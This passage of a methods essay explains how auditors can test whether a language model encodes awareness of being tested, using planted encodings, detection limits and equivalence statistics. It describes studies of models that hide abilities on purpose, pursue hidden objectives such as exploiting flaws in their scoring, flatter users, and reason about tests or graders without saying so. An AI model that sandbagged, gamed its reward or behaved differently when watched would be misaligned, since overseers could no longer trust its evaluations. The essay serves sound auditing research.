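Searching for an easy concept in the same model tests whether the recording and training work, but not whether the inputs and labels bring out the concept under audit. To test that, the auditor can run the whole search on a related model known to have the concept. In the example, this could be a copy of the model fine-tuned to point out when a prompt looks like a test.

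*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used a control of this kind. Eight open models could not report whether Ferrara had altered their internal computation. To check that the experiment could register a correct report, Ferrara trained a copy of one model on 400 alterations, then tested it on 100 new ones and 100 runs without an alteration. The copy classified all 200 correctly. Ferrara notes that no errors in 100 trials is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%.

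Such a copy may encode the concept much more strongly than an ordinarily trained model would. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools which help auditors find implanted behaviours may not help with those that arise naturally. A search that succeeds on the copy could still miss a weak encoding in the original.

### Planting encodings of known shape and strength

To learn how weak a signal the search can detect, the auditor can plant one. They assign "yes" and "no" to the inputs at random, so that nothing in the original activations helps a probe predict the labels of new inputs. They then add to each activation a vector that depends on its label. In the table, v and w are random perpendicular unit vectors, s is the strength, and a and b are each +1 or −1 at random.

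| Shape | What the auditor adds | Simplest suitable probe |
|---|---|---|
| Line | s·v for yes, −s·v for no | Linear |
| Plane | s·(a·v + b·w), where a = b for yes and a = −b for no | Quadratic |
| Ring | s·(cos θ·v + sin θ·w), where θ is the angle of one of seven days; yes for Monday, Wednesday and Friday | Cubic, or a small neural network |
| Magnitude | s·a·v for yes, 0.4·s·a·v for no | Quadratic |

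Passing the controls for lines does not show that a search can find the other three shapes. The controls may also expose a weakness in the search itself. Suppose the auditor reduces 4,096 dimensions to the top 64 principal components before fitting a quadratic probe. A random direction keeps on average only 1.6% of its squared length in those 64 dimensions, so the search will miss planes and rings unless they account for enough variance to be among the top components.

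Astronomers test their detectors in the same way. *Missed Detections and False Alarms in a CNN Technosignature Detector* (2026) tests a neural network that searches radio telescope data for signs of alien technology. Ten kinds of signal were added at five strengths to each of 300 real recordings, giving 15,000 cases. The test signals were added after the recordings had been rescaled, whereas the signals in the detector's training data were added before rescaling. An auditor should avoid this mismatch by planting signals before any rescaling that the probes rely on.

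Adding a signal to stored activations tests only the probe, while adding it at an early layer as the model runs also tests whether the search can find a signal that later layers have processed. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) injected 58 concepts at layer 12 of a language model at several strengths, then used a tool they had trained on layer 24 to describe the activations in words. The tool named the injected concepts more reliably from layers 12 and 18 than from layer 24, so a detection limit measured at one layer may not hold at another.

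Random directions are also imperfect stand-ins for concepts. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), a probe correctly located a vector injected into a model's activations 86.1% of the time when the vector represented a concept and 80.2% when it was random, compared with 12.0% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. It makes sense to plant both concept vectors and random ones.

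### From planted encodings to a detection limit

The detection limit is the weakest strength at which the search finds nearly all the planted concepts. A planted concept counts as found only if the full procedure reports it as present, by the same rule it would apply to the real concept. The auditor can estimate the limit by testing a few planted concepts at each strength, then confirm it by testing many more at the estimated limit.

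If the search missed 5% of plants, its chance of finding 59 in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. Finding 59 of 59 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. If the search misses one, the auditor needs 93 plants in total to support the same claim. The plants must be independent, with new directions and random labels each time, because 59 versions of one plant provide little more evidence than a single trial.

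Testing four shapes takes 236 plants. If each plant requires 96 probes, the auditor has to train about 22,700 probes. This is feasible for small probes. Sion trained 2,150 of them in about an hour and a half of processor time, but larger probes and data sets would take longer.

The strength of a planted signal also has to be measured on the same scale as that of a real concept. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) compares language models with brain recordings and uses planted signals to find how strong a signal must be for the analysis to detect it 80% of the time. According to the paper, this strength is not on the same scale as real brain signals.

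*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring planted and real signals in the same way. It reports a negative result about measurements of neural networks in training, followed by a check with a planted signal. The test detected this signal reliably only once it was about 7.7 times as strong as what was measured in the real data, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals. In an audit, one could compare the planted signals with concepts that probes easily find in the same model, such as the sentiment of a review.

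The search should also run on copies with random labels and no plant, to measure how often it raises a false alarm. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why this matters, using models that each had a different secret word. For one base model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other secret words, so "book" was weak evidence of success even when it was correct.

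A detection limit applies only to encodings like the ones the auditor planted. It doesn't cover the onion encoding of Csordás and colleagues, or information spread thinly over many tokens, unless the auditor plants those too. Planted signals also can't show that the inputs bring out the real concept, because the auditor adds them regardless of what the input is about. The auditor still needs the related model for that.

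### How many examples the search needs

Suppose the auditor trains linear, quadratic and neural probes on the last prompt token at each of the 32 layers. This gives 96 combinations of layer and probe. The auditor has decided in advance that an AUC of 0.55 or more would matter.

Every combination has to pass, because the claim is that none of these probes can detect the concept at any of these layers. One combination with an AUC of 0.90 would refute the claim, but the average would be only 0.504 if the other 95 scored 0.50. The usual correction for multiple tests is unnecessary. If any combination has a true AUC of at least 0.55, it has at most a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, so the chance that every combination passes is also at most 5%.

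The bar has to apply to the upper end of a confidence interval. If it applied to the observed score, a combination with a true AUC of exactly 0.55 would pass about half the time. For a probe that does no better than chance, the standard error of the AUC is

√((n₁ + n₀ + 1) / (12·n₁·n₀)),

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of test examples in the two classes. To put the one-sided 95% upper limit below 0.55, the observed AUC must be at least 1.645 standard errors below it.

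| Test examples per class | Standard error | Observed AUC must be below | Chance that an absent concept passes one combination | Chance that it passes all 96, if the results are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.520 | 86% | Less than one in a million |
| 1,500 | 0.011 | 0.533 | 99.9% | 91% |
| 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.541 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With 500 examples per class, an auditor could almost never show that an absent concept is absent. Results from neighbouring layers are not really independent, which raises the chance of passing, but to no more than 86%. Applying the bar to the observed scores would let an absent concept pass all 96 about 74% of the time, but would remove the protection against missing a concept that is present.

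**Clustered examples.** The formula assumes that the test examples are independent, but examples from the same family resemble each other. Suppose the 5,000 examples per class come from 50 families, with a correlation of 0.05 within each family. By a standard approximation, they are equivalent to about 840 independent examples. The standard error rises to 0.014, and the chance that an absent concept passes all 96 falls to about 6%. Resampling whole families, as Sion did, gives a more realistic interval than resampling individual examples.

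**Badly learned directions.** The table covers only random error in the test, but the probe may also have learned a poor direction. Suppose all 4,096 dimensions vary equally and independently, and the best possible linear probe has an AUC of 0.64. A difference of means computed from 5,000 training examples per class would reach only about 0.55, because small errors in thousands of irrelevant dimensions add up. If the best probe's AUC were 0.55, the difference of means would score 0.507, and an auditor could easily conclude that the concept was absent, so the bar can't replace the planted encodings.

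The assumed chance level, or the score expected from guessing, may be wrong. Sion first counted a pair of problems as a success if the probe got both right, and assumed that guessing would achieve this 25% of the time. But the correct answers in a pair are opposites, so a probe that always gives opposite answers gets both right half the time by guessing. In a simulation with such a probe, the original rule produced a false discovery every time. Running the full decision rule on simulated data that lack the concept would expose this kind of error.

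### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "absent"

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data rule out chance performance. With 20 examples per class, even an AUC of 0.65 wouldn't differ significantly from 0.5, so a small enough study will usually find no significant difference, whatever the model encodes.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. Sion's final result was 52.1%, with a 95% interval from 48.0% to 55.7%. This isn't significantly different from guessing, but it would also fail an equivalence test with a threshold of 55%, so "not detected" was the right description. Sion considered a new test with about 600 families, but it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting a true advantage of two percentage points.

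With a very large sample, a statistically significant effect can be too small to matter. Ferrara's main experiment had 11,216 pairs of runs with and without an alteration, and the models' reports distinguished them with an AUC of about 0.5007. This was statistically above chance, but an equivalence test put the advantage below 0.0015, which would be useless for monitoring.

That bound covers only sampling error. Ferrara had discarded answers that the scoring program couldn't read. If these had instead been counted as no evidence of a change, the estimate would have moved by 32 times its original size, to below chance. The rule for missing answers therefore belongs in the plan, along with the threshold.

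### Searching without labels

If the probes find nothing, the auditor's labels may not match how the model divides up its inputs. For example, the model might distinguish exams from conversations without having a general category for tests. The dictionary features or blocks most active on the prompts can suggest a better definition, which the auditor then has to test on new families.

This step needs positive controls too. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a search for three objectives planted in each of two models, including one to promote a fictional dessert brand. The researchers trained SAEs on the parts of the activations that an existing reference dictionary couldn't explain. The features that differed most between the relevant prompts and control prompts clearly matched the planted objectives. Suppressing these objectives in the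 activations reduced the behaviour from 100% of responses to none.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers trained a separate SAE for each objective and chose prompts that elicited that objective. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have a harder task.

### Intervening, eliciting and retraining

If the auditor has no candidate subspace to swap, they can start by comparing the model's responses to matched prompts with and without evidence of a test. If the responses differ consistently across many wordings, something in the activations must carry the difference. The auditor can then swap whole activations between the two prompts, layer by layer and token by token, to locate it, and use that location when they return to the probes.

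Showing that behaviour doesn't change also takes a large sample. If the model complies with about 18% of harmful requests, the average Nayan and colleagues found, the auditor needs about 8,000 requests in each condition to have a 90% chance of showing that evidence of a test shifts this rate by less than two percentage points. Using matched requests can reduce this number.

Next, the auditor asks the model directly whether a prompt looks like a test, giving it a few worked examples. A model that is hiding an ability could still fail on purpose. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that no behavioural test can distinguish a weaker model from an exact imitation of it. A claim that a concept is absent, if based only on behaviour, therefore assumes that the model is cooperating.

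Training can partly remove that assumption. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of models that had learned to hide an ability. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability. Here too, the auditor needs a comparison model that never learned the concept.

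### What present audits do

Published audits mostly look for hidden problems, and few try to establish that a concept is absent. Their main positive control is the auditing game, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. Taylor and colleagues ran a harder game with five models, some of which hid their abilities. The auditors classified one of the five correctly, and two when they were allowed to train the models. The researchers caution that ten models, including those from a trial game, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

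*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
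| Conversation, plus a tool that generates varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus vectors intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Even the best tool missed the behaviour in 42% of investigations, so failing to find a behaviour is weak evidence that it is absent. The success rate also varied with how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across all tools for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that read or change activations helped a little with the easiest group, but on average they made the agent worse at auditing models trained more strongly not to confess.

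For one behaviour, SAEs raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8. In other cases, the tool found relevant features but the agent did not draw the right conclusion from them. An audit's detection rate therefore depends on the auditor as well as the tools. Sheshadri and colleagues add that their models may be easier to audit than ones whose problems emerge more diffusely, because training a model on a narrow behaviour leaves clear traces.

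Anthropic also audits its models with natural language autoencoders. One language model describes an activation in a short text, and another reconstructs the activation from that text alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

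To look for awareness of being tested, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of the transcripts in each of 10 evaluations, out of 16. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its responses. They also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

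The same study contains a false negative. In an evaluation of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected awareness of being tested less often than the model's responses openly stated it. Fifty tokens were too few to cover responses thousands of tokens long, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to such statements did not mention a test. Since the method can miss a concept that the model has just stated, failing to detect an unstated concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

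The researchers also gave the method to AI agents auditing a model with the same hidden objective as in the 2025 game. The agents could identify the objective without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. But the output of a version trained on a later layer never mentioned flaws in the scoring system, though it often mentioned particular habits the model had learned from those flaws.

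Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers later used the method during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 and found cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the response mentioned. They give three possible reasons why a description might leave something out: the activation doesn't contain it, mentioning it doesn't help the reconstruction, or the describing model hasn't learned to report it. Only the first would support a claim of absence, and a reader can't tell from the description alone which reason applies.

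Applying the method to a modified model adds another problem, because the descriptions may omit a concept at most token positions. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from an autoencoder trained on the original model named a fine-tuned copy's secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions. At 14%, an auditor would need 20 independent positions for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once, and more in practice because neighbouring positions resemble each other.

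The descriptions may also contain errors. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) shows that a false statement can still help to reconstruct the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the method mainly to suggest explanations, which they then check in other ways. This seems the right role for it, and an auditor can use it the same way in the search without labels.

### Wording the finding

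Neither "the model has no concept of being tested" nor "the model does not know that it is being tested" would be a defensible finding, however thorough the audit. The three model findings below, with invented figures, show what an auditor could write instead. The weakest reports only that particular probes failed:

> Linear probes at layer 20 did not distinguish prompts with evidence of a test from matched prompts without it (AUC 0.52, 95% interval 0.46 to 0.58, 200 test examples per class). We ran no positive controls. The result does not establish whether the model encodes this distinction.

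This finding requires only a labelled data set and a valid interval. The interval includes values above 0.55, so the result couldn't support a claim of absence even if the controls had worked.

A stronger finding sets a limit on what the probes can read:

> Linear, quadratic and neural probes could not make this distinction with an AUC of 0.55 or more at the last prompt token in any of the 32 layers. The upper 95% confidence limit was below 0.55 for all 96 combinations of probe and layer, using 5,000 test examples per class from 1,000 families that were absent from training. The same search found the distinction in a copy of the model trained to recognise tests, and found all 59 planted encodings of each of four shapes, at the strengths listed for each shape.

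Before reporting this finding, the auditor needs to complete the first four steps of the audit, including calculating intervals that allow for similarities within families. The finding covers only whether the distinction can be read at one token position, not whether the model could use it in some other way.

The strongest defensible statement of absence adds evidence from the remaining steps:

> Within these limits, we found no sign that the model encodes this distinction, uses it or can readily learn to use it. A search without labels found the planted encodings but no structure related to the distinction. Evidence of a test changed the rate of refusals by less than two percentage points. Given ten worked examples, the model identified tests no better than guessing, within a margin of five percentage points. It needed as much training to learn to identify them as a comparison model that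 had never seen descriptions of tests. These results do not cover other kinds of prompt, weaker encodings, or shapes we did not plant.

The comparison model is the hardest part to obtain, because it must have a similar design and be trained on data filtered to remove the concept. Without one, the auditor can report how much training the audited model needed to use the distinction, but should leave out the claim that it can't readily learn to do so.
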